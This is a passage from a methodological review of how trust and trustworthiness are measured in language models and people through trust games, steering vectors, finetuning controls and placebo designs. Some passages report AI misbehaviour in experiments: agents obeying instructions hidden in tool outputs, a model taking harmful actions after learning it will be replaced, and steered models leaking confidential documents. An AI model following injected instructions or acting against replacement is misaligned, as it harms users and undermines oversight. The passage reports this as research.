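Trust also matters when no money changes hands. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, studied whether a model acts on claims it cannot check. They used Claude Opus 5 to write 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. In one conversation, a user asks for a command that will overwrite a shared code repository, and claims to have already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives a command that overwrites everything. The distrustful reply gives a version that works only if nobody has added anything new. Both replies help the user, so the distrustful one is not a refusal.

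The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and learned a steering vector for each layer. Adding these vectors made the trusting replies more likely, and subtracting them made the distrustful replies more likely. They tested the method on six models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families with 200 new conversations. A separate model compared each pair of steered and unsteered replies and picked the more trusting one. It did this in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first reply. Steering changed reliance on the user's claims in the intended direction in all six models.

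The effect also appeared in agents that use software tools. In one test, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a list of bank transactions. Qwen3.5-27B followed these instructions in 33.6% of cases without steering and in 7.1% with strong steering towards distrust.

A model that has become incompetent will also fall for fewer attacks, so Lasnier and colleagues repeated the tests without the harmful content. Most models did nearly as well on these harmless tasks with moderate steering towards distrust as without it, but some did much worse with strong steering. OLMo 3 7B's score on one set of harmless tasks fell from 30.3% to 7.2%, so part of its apparent caution under strong steering was a loss of ability. On four tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use, moderate steering changed the average score by less than three points.

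The researchers also compared their trust vectors with existing ones for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. The average cosine similarities were within 0.02 of zero, about what random vectors would give. Steering with the refusal or sycophancy vector did not reproduce the effect of the trust vectors. The sycophancy vector changed most scores by less than five points, and the refusal vector badly damaged performance on harmless tasks.

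The refusal and sycophancy vectors are meaningful shams, but Lasnier and colleagues added them at a single layer, without matching their size to that of the trust vectors, which acted at every layer. A trust vector added at a single layer was also much weaker. In a test where a model learns that its company plans to replace or restrict it, strong steering towards distrust at every layer cut harmful actions by Qwen3.5-9B from 21.0% to 1.7%, while the single-layer vector cut them only to 14.7%. A fair comparison would use the same layers and the same size for every vector.

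Their most informative control applied the same vectors in different places. Steering both the user's messages and the tools' outputs towards distrust cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 14.3% to 1.1%. Steering only the user's messages raised it to 21.2%. A general increase in caution should have lowered the rate in both cases. The researchers suggest that a model that relies less on the user may rely more on the tools' outputs, which contain the attacker's instructions.

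Another result counts against a general change in boldness. Steering towards trust made models more likely to leak confidential documents when an outsider asked for them, but not more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had requested. A model that had become more reckless in general might have done more of both.

Lasnier and colleagues do not describe controls that use random vectors of equal size or an uncertain choice without a person. The second omission matters more here because many of the distrustful replies are also the more careful ones, so vectors trained on such pairs could represent "take precautions" as well as "doubt this person". A matched test could replace the user's word with an automatic status check known to be right nine times out of ten. If steering changed the choice of command as much as it did with the user's word, it would be changing how the model handles uncertainty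 in general.

### Control texts for further training

Further training changes a model in many ways at once. It adds facts, alters the model's writing style and can weaken its ability to follow instructions. Comparing the resulting model with the original is therefore like comparing a drug with no treatment. A proper placebo is the same amount of training on texts that lack only the feature being tested.

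Kumar and colleagues built several such sets of texts around the one that portrayed AI users as exploitative.

| Control texts | Explanation they test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | Any further training has this effect |
| Users who only want to finish a task | Reading about AI users has this effect, whatever their motives |
| Users who pursue their own goals fairly | Self-interest is enough, without exploitation |
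| Misfortunes that nobody caused | Gloomy text has this effect |
| Exploitative users, with little about how the AI behaves | The model imitates badly behaved assistants |
| Misbehaving AI systems | Any text about wrongdoing and AI has this effect |

The second and third sets come closest to a placebo. Kumar and colleagues started from 1,625 scenarios based on public reports of how people use AI. For each document, they fixed the task, the user's occupation, the genre, the outline and the target length, then had a model write four versions that differed in the user's motive. Each set had 12,358 training documents. But their main trust-game results compare only the prosocial, antisocial and original models, so they leave out the sham that best matches the treatment.

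Stories of exploitation are both unpleasant and about people, and either quality might affect the model. The texts about misfortune help separate the two. Kumar and colleagues wrote them as pairs of stories about luck, such as a late frost that just missed a vineyard and one that killed every bud. They used another model to screen out any story in which a person caused or relieved the outcome.

An earlier version of this control failed because it used factual accounts of accidents and crimes, whose dry style left the tone of the model's replies as positive as before. The researchers therefore had the new stories rated for tone before training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the stories of misfortune averaged −1.69 and the stories of good luck averaged 1.63. The researchers also removed sentences saying that nobody was to blame, which had appeared in 64% of the misfortune stories. If these had stayed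 in, the control might itself have taught the model something about blame.

When asked what a user had in mind, the model trained on texts about misfortune used words such as "manipulation" in about 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the antisocial copies. Gloomy text alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the antisocial copies' suspicion of users. The evidence would be stronger with more than one training run for each set.

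The misfortune set is a placebo for beliefs about people, but it may be an active treatment for attitudes to risk. It contains thousands of stories in which chance ruins people, which could make a model warier of lotteries. This makes the set useful for separating caution about people from caution about risk in general. The two would be distinguishable if training on misfortune lowered transfers to a device and to a person equally, while training on exploitation lowered transfers only to the person.

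The fifth set keeps the users' bad intentions but leaves out most descriptions of what the AI assistant does. Copies trained on it endorsed the claims about users as firmly as the antisocial copies did, but they played differently. They sent an unfamiliar person $5.14 on average, compared with $3.47 for the antisocial copies. In the dictator game they gave a person $9.39 of their $10, compared with $3.02. Some of what the antisocial copies did in these games may therefore come from the descriptions of assistants, or from other differences between the two sets, rather than from the belief about users. The filter also missed a few documents that described the AI as built for manipulation.

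The texts about misbehaving AI are better described as a second treatment than as a placebo. They hardly changed what the model believed about users: it endorsed the antisocial claims 7.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. But they lowered the return it expected from a stranger after sending the full $10, from $11.30 to $7.52. They also differ from the antisocial texts in genre and subject, and they did much less damage to the model's general conduct. Copies trained on them scored about 85 on a 100-point alignment rating, while copies trained on the antisocial texts scored 23. The comparison shows that texts about wrongdoing don't all have the same effect, but it can't show what an equally strong dose of some other bad influence would do.

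### Two tests called a placebo

Kosfeld and colleagues' hormone-free spray and Zhang and colleagues' puzzles are both called placebos, but they are different kinds of control. The spray was a sham treatment, given to men who played the same trust game as those who received the hormone. The puzzles were an unrelated outcome task, which the model did with the same steering vector applied.

A sham treatment shows whether the ingredient matters or anything given in the same way would have the same effect. If a random vector had also raised the model's investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, the generosity in Zhang and colleagues' vector would have been irrelevant. The puzzles could not have revealed this, because the random vector might have left the puzzle results unchanged too.

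An unrelated task shows whether the treatment has side effects. Lasnier and colleagues' tests of knowledge and reasoning, for example, can detect a treatment that works by damaging the model. But a model can pass these tests even if the treatment isn't specific to trust.

The lottery control also uses a second task, but a related one. A treatment that increases risk-taking should change choices in the lottery but not answers to the puzzles.

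## How should the question be put for trustworthiness?

A lottery control suits the investor because she gives up money before she knows what will come back. In a single round, the trustee moves last, knows exactly how much she has, and decides how to divide it. She faces no such uncertainty, so a taste for gambling cannot explain why she returns anything, and there are no odds for a lottery to match.

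A trustee who wanted only money would keep everything, so one who returns some must have another motive. She may be generous, want equal shares, or want to repay an investor who chose to rely on her. Cox calls this last motive positive reciprocity, and it comes closest to what people usually mean by trustworthiness. To find out whether a person or a model is trustworthy in this sense, researchers need to know whether the trustee would have shared the money even if the investor had not chosen to rely on it.

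### Dividing 48 units

In the game that Kosfeld and colleagues used, both players start with 12 units. If the investor sends all 12, the trustee receives 36 and holds 48, while the investor has nothing. The table shows what two kinds of trustee would return after this transfer and after smaller ones. One wants equal shares, and the other is mildly generous and returns units only while she has more than three times as much as the investor.

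| Investor sends | Investor then has | Trustee then has | Return for equal shares | Return from the mildly generous trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 48 | 24 | 12 |

Both respond only to how much each player has, not to how or why the money was sent. They still return more when the investor sends more, which looks like gratitude, so a link between the amounts sent and returned is not enough to show reciprocity.

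Two controls can reveal reciprocity. In a dictator game with the same sum to divide, the trustee starts with 48 units and the other player with none. With an imposed transfer, the investor starts with 12 units and a chance device sends them all to the trustee. Suppose a trustee returns 18 units when the investor chose to send the money and 12 in each control. Then 12 of the 18 units come from generosity or a wish for fairer shares, and 6 are a response to the investor's choice. A trustee who returns 24 units in all three versions is sharing equally and shows no sign of reciprocity.

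These controls do not separate generosity from a preference for equal shares. An experimenter could separate them by also tripling the money on its way back. A trustee with 48 units who wants equal shares would now return 12 instead of 24, leaving both players with 36. A generous trustee has no such reason to halve her gift, because each unit she returns now gives the other player three.

### Does it matter that the investor chose?

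Cox ran the dictator control with 32 pairs of students. Each trustee received the same amount as a trustee in Cox's ordinary trust game, and the other player received what the investor in that game had kept. Cox did not tell the trustees that earlier players' decisions had determined these amounts, in case they wanted to reward the other player for someone else's kindness.

Trustees returned $4.94 on average in the trust game and $2.06 in the control. They would therefore probably have returned about 40% of what looked like repayment without any act of trust. The remaining $2.88 is evidence of reciprocity, but it isn't strong. One of Cox's three tests of the difference gave a one-sided p-value of 0.018, another gave 0.061, and the third found no significant difference.

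Two online replications did not find the difference. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) gave players $1 instead of $10. Trustees returned 34% of what they received in the trust game and 29% in the control. The study was no larger than Cox's, and its results are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as his relative to the stakes. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity: A Replication* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) recruited Americans online and also found that trustees who received the money automatically did not return significantly less. Both replications confirmed Cox's result for investors, who sent more when the other player could repay them.

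Nava Ashraf and colleagues, whose experiment Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, found another sign that sharing matters more than repayment. Their trustees also played a dictator game. The researchers then calculated how much each trustee would have to return in the trust game to divide the money between the two players in the same ratio as in the dictator game. A trustee who had kept three quarters, for example, would return 12 of her 48 units. These predictions explained almost as much of the variation in returns as the dictator gifts and the investors' transfers did together.

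The best evidence for reciprocity comes from an experiment that imposed some of the transfers. Zak, Kurzban and Matzner (2005), in *Oxytocin is associated with human trustworthiness*, had students in Los Angeles play for the $10 they had earned by turning up. In one condition, investors chose how much to send. In the other, each investor publicly drew a ball numbered from 0 to 10 from an urn and had to send that amount. Trustees therefore received similar sums in both conditions, but the money was a sign of trust only when investors had chosen the amount.

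| | Investor chose the transfer | Urn determined the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 48 | 19 |
| Average transfer before tripling | $5.52 | $5.63 |
| Average return | $6.96 | $3.58 |
| Share of the money received that trustees returned | 41% | 25% |
| Correlation between transfer and return | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Trustees returned significantly more when the investor had chosen to send the money. They may also have felt sorry for investors who lost their pay to the urn, which would raise returns in that condition and make reciprocity look weaker than it is. The correlations are less informative because, with only 19 trustees in the urn condition, a difference this large between them would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

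Zak and colleagues also took blood immediately after each decision. Trustees whose investors had chosen the transfer had 41% more oxytocin on average than those in the urn condition, though this difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. In the first group, trustees with more oxytocin returned more. The researchers could not tell whether the hormone caused the larger returns or the returns raised the hormone, but they favoured the first.

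Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, on which Zak also worked, tests that explanation more directly. Oxytocin did not significantly change how much trustees returned at any size of transfer. The researchers suggest that oxytocin helps people approach a stranger, which only the investor has to do, while the trustee responds to the investor's transfer. The null result counts against the idea that oxytocin makes people trustworthy, although an experiment with so few participants could have missed a modest effect.

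### When repayment becomes a gamble

Risk returns if the same two players meet again. Suppose they have two rounds left and the investor has just sent 12 units, which became 36. The trustee can keep it all, in which case the investor will send nothing in the last round. Or she can return 18 and hope to receive another 36, which she plans to keep. If q is the chance that the investor sends 12 again, returning the 18 units pays on average when

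36 × q > 18, so q > ½

Returning money is now an investment in future trust. The decision depends on how the trustee expects the investor to behave and on how much risk the trustee will accept, so a lottery control makes sense again. The matching lottery would cost 18 units and pay 36 with probability q.

When the last round is announced, the trustee has nothing to gain from a good reputation in that round, so a selfish trustee keeps everything. An investor who foresees this sends nothing in that round, so the trustee also gains nothing by returning money in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A trustee who still returns money in the last round must have a motive other than reputation, while one who stops there probably returned money earlier to encourage the investor to send more.

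Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told them how many rounds there would be. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and over half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. This drop in the announced last round is good evidence that the earlier cooperation depended on there being more rounds to play, though the model may also have known the textbook advice to defect in the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and about 57% of the time in the last, compared with 10–20% for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

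Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Even if they do value cooperation, the result does not distinguish generosity from reciprocity. The prisoner's dilemma is also an imperfect substitute for the trustee's decision. Both players move at once, so cooperating in the last round is a gamble on what the other will do, whereas a trustee already knows what the investor has done.

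The last-round test works only if the model has been told which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake in its first version, which judged models' cooperation over 15 rounds by the standard for a game with a known end, even though the prompts never told the models when the game would end. Their cooperation stayed at around 90% to the end, which could have been a sensible investment for players who expected more rounds.

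Secrecy can also remove the investment motive. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which one player can help another at a loss to itself, and no pair meets twice. In the version where nobody else learns about the help, it cannot bring future reward. GPT-4o Mini still helped 36% of the time in this version and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Zhu and colleagues report that models built for reasoning helped when gossip about past behaviour made it worthwhile, and otherwise did not. Such a model might seem trustworthy in a repeated trust game but keep everything in a private game played only once.

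### What models return

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) used Kosfeld and colleagues' stakes to compare ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard with 82 women from an earlier experiment. The researchers questioned the models through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results are for systems that are now several generations old. The games lasted one round or six.

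The table shows the average share of her total holdings, including her own 12 units, that the trustee returned. For the six-round game, it covers only the first round. The last two columns show models told to play selfishly and people who had given away less than a tenth of their money in a dictator game.

| | One round | Six rounds | One round, selfish | Six rounds, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
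| People | 17% | 34% | 18% | 28% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% | 7% | 19% |
| Claude | 23% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Bard | 27% | 17% | 17% | 9% |

All three models returned more than people did in the one-round game when the models were not told to be selfish. They still returned less than an equal split would require, which is 33% to 50% of the trustee's holdings, depending on the transfer.

Trustees returned twice as large a share when they expected to meet the same partner again. They probably did this partly to encourage future trust, but investors also sent more in the six-round game. A trustee who wants both players to end up with equal amounts returns a larger share after a larger transfer, so encouraging future trust cannot explain the whole increase.

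When told to be selfish, ChatGPT-4 came closest to the pattern expected of an investing trustee, returning little in a single round and more when further rounds were to come. Claude, given the same instruction, kept everything in both games, although returning some money might have earned it more over six rounds. Without the instruction, neither Claude nor Bard returned a larger share in the six-round game than in the single-round game.

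The models also responded weakly to how much the investor sent. In the six-round game, when an investor sent 10 percentage points more of his money, people returned about 3 points more of theirs. Claude returned 1 point more and Bard 0.3. In another version, where a die roll could end the game after any round, Claude's response was even smaller and Bard returned slightly less after larger transfers. A trustee who wanted either to reciprocate or to equalise the payoffs would have returned more.

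Ou and colleagues gave the dictator game to the people but not to the models, and they never had chance decide the transfer. The results therefore show that ChatGPT-4 returned more money than people did, but not that it was more trustworthy. It might have given away a third of any sum it held, whether or not anyone had trusted it.

It is also unclear whether anyone trusted the models at all. Each model played against itself, and the researchers collected 30 one-round games in each request. Because the same conversation produced both the investor's choice and the trustee's response, the model may have been writing plausible pairs of numbers instead of reacting to another player. The 600 to 700 games for each model also came from only about 20 requests, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate decisions.

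Experiments with models as investors cannot fill this gap. Kumar and colleagues included a dictator game and a chance device, but measured what models sent, not what they returned. In people, how much someone sends is only loosely related to how much they return. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a study by Ananish Chaudhuri and Lata Gangadharan in which 100 people played both roles. Those who sent at least half their money as investors returned 16% as trustees, and those who sent less returned 18%.

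### What models expect other trustees to return

The chains of forecasts that Yan and colleagues used to find a model's initial expectation of trustees work as follows.

1. The researchers choose a starting share between 10% and 90%, such as 90%.
2. They imagine five investors who send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The trustees receive three times as much, $75 in total.
3. A computer decides at random whether each of the 75 dollars goes back, with a 90% chance for each.
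4. The model sees the five results and predicts what share the next trustee will return.
5. That prediction replaces the 90%, the computer generates five new results, and the model predicts again without seeing the old ones.

The researchers ran 270 chains of 30 predictions for each model.

Each prediction should combine the five results with the model's prior expectation. Suppose that expectation is the human one described earlier, a return of 37% weighted as 17 dollars. The 75 new dollars then make up 75/92, or about 82%, of the prediction, and the prior expectation makes up the other 18%. On average, each prediction moves 18% of the way from the last one towards 37%. A chain that starts at 90% should reach about 80% after one prediction, 44% after ten and 38% after twenty.

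The later predictions still vary from chain to chain, and Yan and colleagues take their distribution as the model's prior. The two match exactly only if the model draws each prediction at random from the possible shares, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each. A model that always reported its average expectation would produce a narrower distribution. In the example above, the standard deviation would be about 8 percentage points instead of 11. The distribution is therefore a more reliable guide to the prior's centre than to its spread.

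GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.13 from the human distribution (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). Its answers were forecasts about another player, so they show that it could predict realistically how people behave as trustees, but not that it would behave like them, since a dishonest agent could make the same forecasts.

Yan and colleagues checked whether these expectations predicted GPT-4.1's own behaviour. They showed it one earlier exchange, made it the trustee and asked how much it would return. Predictions from a statistical model that combined the earlier exchange with GPT-4.1's prior correlated at 0.82 with what GPT-4.1 actually returned. The human prior did almost as well, also at 0.82 when rounded, and a prior that treated every share as equally likely reached 0.79, so most of the predictive power came from the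 earlier exchange. GPT-4.1 may have been copying the earlier trustee, and without a dictator game or an imposed transfer, the check cannot show that it was repaying trust.

The method also assumes that a trustee returns the same share whatever amount she receives. The researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong. It is wrong for the mildly generous trustee described earlier, who returns none of the 12 units she receives after a small transfer but a third of the 36 she receives after a large one.

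In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues described the investor's character and asked GPT-4.1 what share the trustee would return. It predicted 18% for an investor who was neither warm nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only warm and 45% for one who was both. The investors sent the same amounts in every case, so larger transfers cannot explain the differences. GPT-4.1 may predict that people are more generous to those they like, or it may treat a transfer from a warm person as a sign of more goodwill. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell it that chance had determined the transfers and check whether it still predicted higher returns for warm investors.

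## Which assumptions of human experiments fail for a subject without a body?

Researchers designed the lottery control and the placebo for people. They assumed that each participant is a separate individual, and that a treatment such as a nasal spray works through a channel the participant can't read. They also assumed that the money is real, that the participant believes the partner exists, and that she doesn't know what the study is about. Finally, they assumed that similar behaviour in two subjects probably has similar causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such experiments assume an embodied subject with beliefs, desires and a self that continues through time, none of which language models have in any obvious sense.

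Some failed assumptions make the comparison invalid because the two conditions no longer differ only in the factor being tested, while others leave the measured difference valid but change what it means.

### A thousand answers are not a thousand participants

Testing 1,000 people shows how much people differ, so their average is evidence about people who were not tested. If an experimenter gives one model the same prompt 1,000 times, she has tested only one system, and all the answers share whatever is peculiar to its trained parameters. Lin (2025) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that treating such answers as independent participants makes the error bars too narrow.

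*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) considers treating a model as a single representative agent. On that view, the model's answers vary as one person's would if she were asked the same question repeatedly. Researchers still often count each answer as a separate subject. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used an earlier dataset of 60 "LLM-participants" per model to check the precision of its estimates. That check shows how much the results would change with another 60 from the same model, but not how much they would change with a different model.

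Suppose that the average amount models send in a trust game varies between models with a standard deviation of $2, and that one model's answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of $1. If a researcher collects n answers from each of m models, the standard error of the average, as an estimate for models in general, is

√(2²/m + 1²/(m × n))

The table shows three ways to collect 1,000 answers.

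| Models | Answers from each | Standard error if every answer counts as a participant | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $0.03 | $2.00 |
| 10 | 100 | about $0.07 | $0.63 |
| 50 | 20 | about $0.07 | $0.28 |

With a million answers from one model, the first error would shrink to a tenth of a cent, but the second would stay at $2. The researcher would not know the size of the second error, because a single model gives no information about how models differ. At a temperature of zero, every answer may be the same, in which case the first error is zero.

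Counting a model's repeated answers as separate participants can greatly understate the uncertainty about what another training run would produce. In the dictator game in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the average gift from the three antisocial copies to a person had a standard error of $2.29 across training runs. If each copy had answered 100 times and someone had counted the answers as 300 participants, the standard error would have been at most 5/√300, or $0.29, because amounts between $0 and $10 cannot have a standard deviation above $5. This is about an eighth of the standard error across training runs.

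Models, training runs and prompt wordings vary, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions or runs treated as clusters. In a hiring experiment in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning put 24 scenarios to each of 43 models five times. They collected more than 5,000 answers but clustered the standard errors by model.

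Even separate models may have a lot in common. Affonso's 25 models came from only seven developers, and models from one developer probably share training data and methods. The 53 invented characters in Xie and colleagues' study are variations of a prompt. They are useful for checking the effects of wording, but they don't make GPT-4 into 53 subjects.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that one kind of training reduced the share models sent in a trust game. In the study's units, the share fell by 2.8, 3.1 and 3.5 in three runs of a Llama 3.1 model, by 3.6 in Qwen3-8B and by 2.4 in Gemma-4-E4B. If the three Llama runs count as one model, the average fall is 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.5. The interval excludes zero but is wide because there are only three models. The share the models expected back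 also fell in all five cases.

A comparison within one model can still be valid when each answer is counted as a participant. If GPT-4 sends more under one prompt than another in 1,000 trials of each, the difference is real for GPT-4 and those two prompts. But the significance test does not support any wider claim.

### What a changed word implies

When a treatment is written into a model's prompt, its wording can also change what the model infers about other conditions. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model decided whether to buy a product. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. As a result, its probability of buying at first rose with the price.

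Replacing a person with a random device may also change the setting that the model imagines. It might picture a psychology laboratory when a person decides the return and a casino when a device does, and casinos pay out less than they take in. In human experiments, random assignment makes participants' backgrounds similar across conditions. It can't do this for a background that the model infers from the condition itself, which can make the comparison invalid.

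Gui and Toubia got plausible results when they told the model about the intervention. A trust experiment could similarly state that a coin toss had decided whether a person or a device would set the return. Lin warns that such an explanation may alter the decision the researcher wanted to study.

Steering vectors and further training avoid this problem. The effects of training can also persist after the model learns that it was trained. Kumar and colleagues' finetuned model copies still disagreed about users' motives after they were told in a message that their finetuning had used false information.

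### Imaginary money and imaginary partners

Experimenters take care to make the partner and the stakes real. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino (2013) had participants invest up to €12 with each of nine trustees. Each trustee walked into the room and sat behind a partition, where the participant could hear but not see them. Participants did not know that the trustees were actors, and their earnings went into envelopes that they signed. An earlier study of similar patients, in which participants were told that their partners were in another city, found no effect of brain damage on investment. Moretto and colleagues think the less realistic exchange may be one reason, along with the smaller sample and the yes-or-no choice.

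A language model neither gains nor loses anything in these games. This matters most for methods that rely on payment to get honest answers, such as asking for a minimum acceptable probability, because misstating that minimum has no consequence for the model.

Horton and colleagues answer a related objection, that models learn from what people say, not what they do. They point out that the training text also contains people's private reasoning about deals, as well as records of purchases and ratings. This may explain how a model could know what people do with real money, but it doesn't show whether the model would choose differently if it had something to lose.

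As long as the money is imaginary in both the trust game and the lottery, the comparison between them is fair, but the result describes how a model handles money that nobody owns. An AI agent with access to a bank account can lose its user's real money. Several of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested took less risk on a human's behalf than on their own, so transfers of imaginary dollars may be a poor guide to what such an agent would do.

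Doubt about the partner is a more serious problem. A model might accept a described lottery as stated but doubt that "another participant" exists to send anything back. It would then send less because of that doubt, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of depending on someone. If the model treats both versions as fiction, the experiment compares its responses to two stories. That is still informative, since real users also usually reach a model as text, but the model may respond differently to a story about a stranger than to a message from one.

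Kumar and colleagues partly addressed doubts about the partners' records by marking some records as verified by the platform. The prosocial and antisocial copies still differed substantially, so these doubts are unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, the label did not establish that a partner existed.

### What if the model recognises the experiment?

In 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues reported that standard psychological procedures could induce the signs of emotions in language models. According to TU Dresden (2026), they tested six models and seven states, including anxiety, sadness and stress. In one test, after the sadness procedure, a model completed sentences with more negative words, as sad people tend to do.

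In the Nautilus interview *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg says that people object at every public talk that the model may recognise the study and produce the expected result to please the researchers. Wekenborg concedes this may be true, but replies that the procedure "changes the output, and that's the important thing".

That answer is good for some purposes. Wekenborg worries that a stressed doctor's messages could make a clinical model's advice worse, and bad advice harms a patient whether or not the model recognised a stress experiment. But the answer does not show that the model has a state resembling sadness. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea says it is unclear whether the models reproduce a state or play a role well. He also notes that the researchers measured the bias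 towards negative words in only one model.

Wekenborg also replies that researchers have begun to look inside models. In one study, changing the internal activity associated with an emotion made the model stop expressing it. This is better evidence of a mechanism, but a model playing a role would also need internal activity to do so.

Models very often recognise the purpose of experiments that use economic games. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations, gave six leading models the instructions from 576 studies and asked them to infer the purpose. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 77% for studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust, and about 95% for ultimatum and dictator games. Older models scored 50.8% in a pilot, but it covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the different mix of studies.

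Some prompts include the name of the experiment, so the model does not have to recognise the experiment itself. For example, the basic trust-game prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with "Standard trust-game experiment."

A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the effect of naming an experiment, using Solomon Asch's conformity study. Asch's participants judged which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors all gave the same wrong answer, and about a third gave the group's answer.

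Bose gave three open-weight models the same task with scripted peers. They almost never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment, even on the textbook version. When the prompt named it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials, while the two Llama models still hardly ever did. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 39.2% of trials when the task used invented strings of symbols instead of lines.

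In some of these answers, the model stated the correct line but still chose the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Bose cautions that the name "Asch conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction to conform. Either way, a researcher who had used only the named version would have found that the model had a strong tendency to yield to a group, though this tendency did not appear at all in the unnamed version.

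Whether recognition ruins a trust experiment depends on what the researcher compares. Suppose that recognising the trust game adds x dollars to every transfer, and recognising the lottery adds y dollars to every stake. In the four-group design, these amounts cancel:

((A + x) − (B + x)) − ((C + y) − (D + y)) = (A − B) − (C − D)

The terms x and y do not cancel if a researcher compares the untreated model's behaviour in the two games, because B − D becomes B − D + (x − y). GPT-4's preference for a person over a bet in Xie and colleagues' study comes from this kind of comparison, so it may partly reflect what GPT-4 had read about each game, just as the low bids in the St. Petersburg game may be a learned answer.

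The cancellation also fails if the treatment changes which training data influences the model's answers. A prompt that mentions oxytocin may bring in text about the 2005 experiment, and the model could then reproduce the interaction effect from that text.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) responds to a study in which models developed shared conventions. It argues that the models may have been reproducing material about coordination games from their training data, and suggests inventing games that no model can have seen. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers say they chose a game whose possible conventions are all equally good, so nothing in the literature specifies which one should emerge.

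They concede that the ultimatum game is different. In informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in that game. The trust game has the same weakness, because its typical human results are well known.

### Does trust need feelings?

The pain of betrayal and hormones, among other things, shape how people trust. One argument against comparing models with people is that if a model has no such feelings or biology, a difference between how it treats a person and how it treats a lottery can't mean what it means in people.

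Moretto and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for the biological side of this argument. They tested ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (a region behind the forehead that helps process emotions and social information), ten patients with damage elsewhere, and ten healthy people. Everyone also played a risk game in which a computer chose the return at random. The average investments, from a mean endowment of €9, were as follows:

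| Group | Invested with a person | Invested with the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to this region | €5.82 | €5.53 |
| Damage elsewhere | €3.71 | €4.69 |
| Healthy | €3.88 | €4.74 |

Both comparison groups invested less with a person than with the computer, but the patients with damage to this region did not. The interaction was statistically significant. General generosity probably doesn't explain this, because the patients returned less than healthy people did when they were trustees (€4.10 compared with €5.72). Moretto and colleagues conclude that the patients did not anticipate the unpleasantness of betrayal and so treated trusting someone as an ordinary risk.

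The computer's returns did not match those of real trustees. If every amount up to the tripled sum was equally likely, the computer paid back €1.50 on average per euro sent, and people may have expected less from a stranger. That could explain why the healthy group favoured the computer, but not why the patients didn't, unless the patients expected more from strangers than the healthy group did. The three groups' expectations did not differ significantly, but with ten people in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

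These patients also show the limits of the biological argument. They seem to have formed ordinary expectations about trustees without the usual reluctance to depend on them. If people can have one without the other, a subject without betrayal aversion can still model others socially. A model's lack of feelings would then rule out betrayal aversion as an explanation of its transfers, but not social modelling.

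The opposing view relies on the functional definition of social modelling, under which any mechanism can produce the expectations. Lin similarly recommends studying "computational analogs", which play the same role in a theory as the human trait but are not assumed to share its mechanism.

Wekenborg similarly defends models of emotion by comparing them with laboratory animals. Switching off a gene can make a mouse behave in ways that resemble a personality disorder. Nobody would say the mouse has the disorder, but researchers can still study some aspects of it.

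The functional definition suits this question better, but it does not make every behavioural difference social. In Lin's example, a model told that everyone agrees with a claim may agree too because texts that mention consensus often go on to agree, without anything that functions as concern for status or belonging. Similarly, the word "stranger" may lower a transfer because it often appears in warnings. Randomly assigning the words shows that "stranger" caused the change, but not that the model considered what the stranger would do.

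### Can a model stand in for people?

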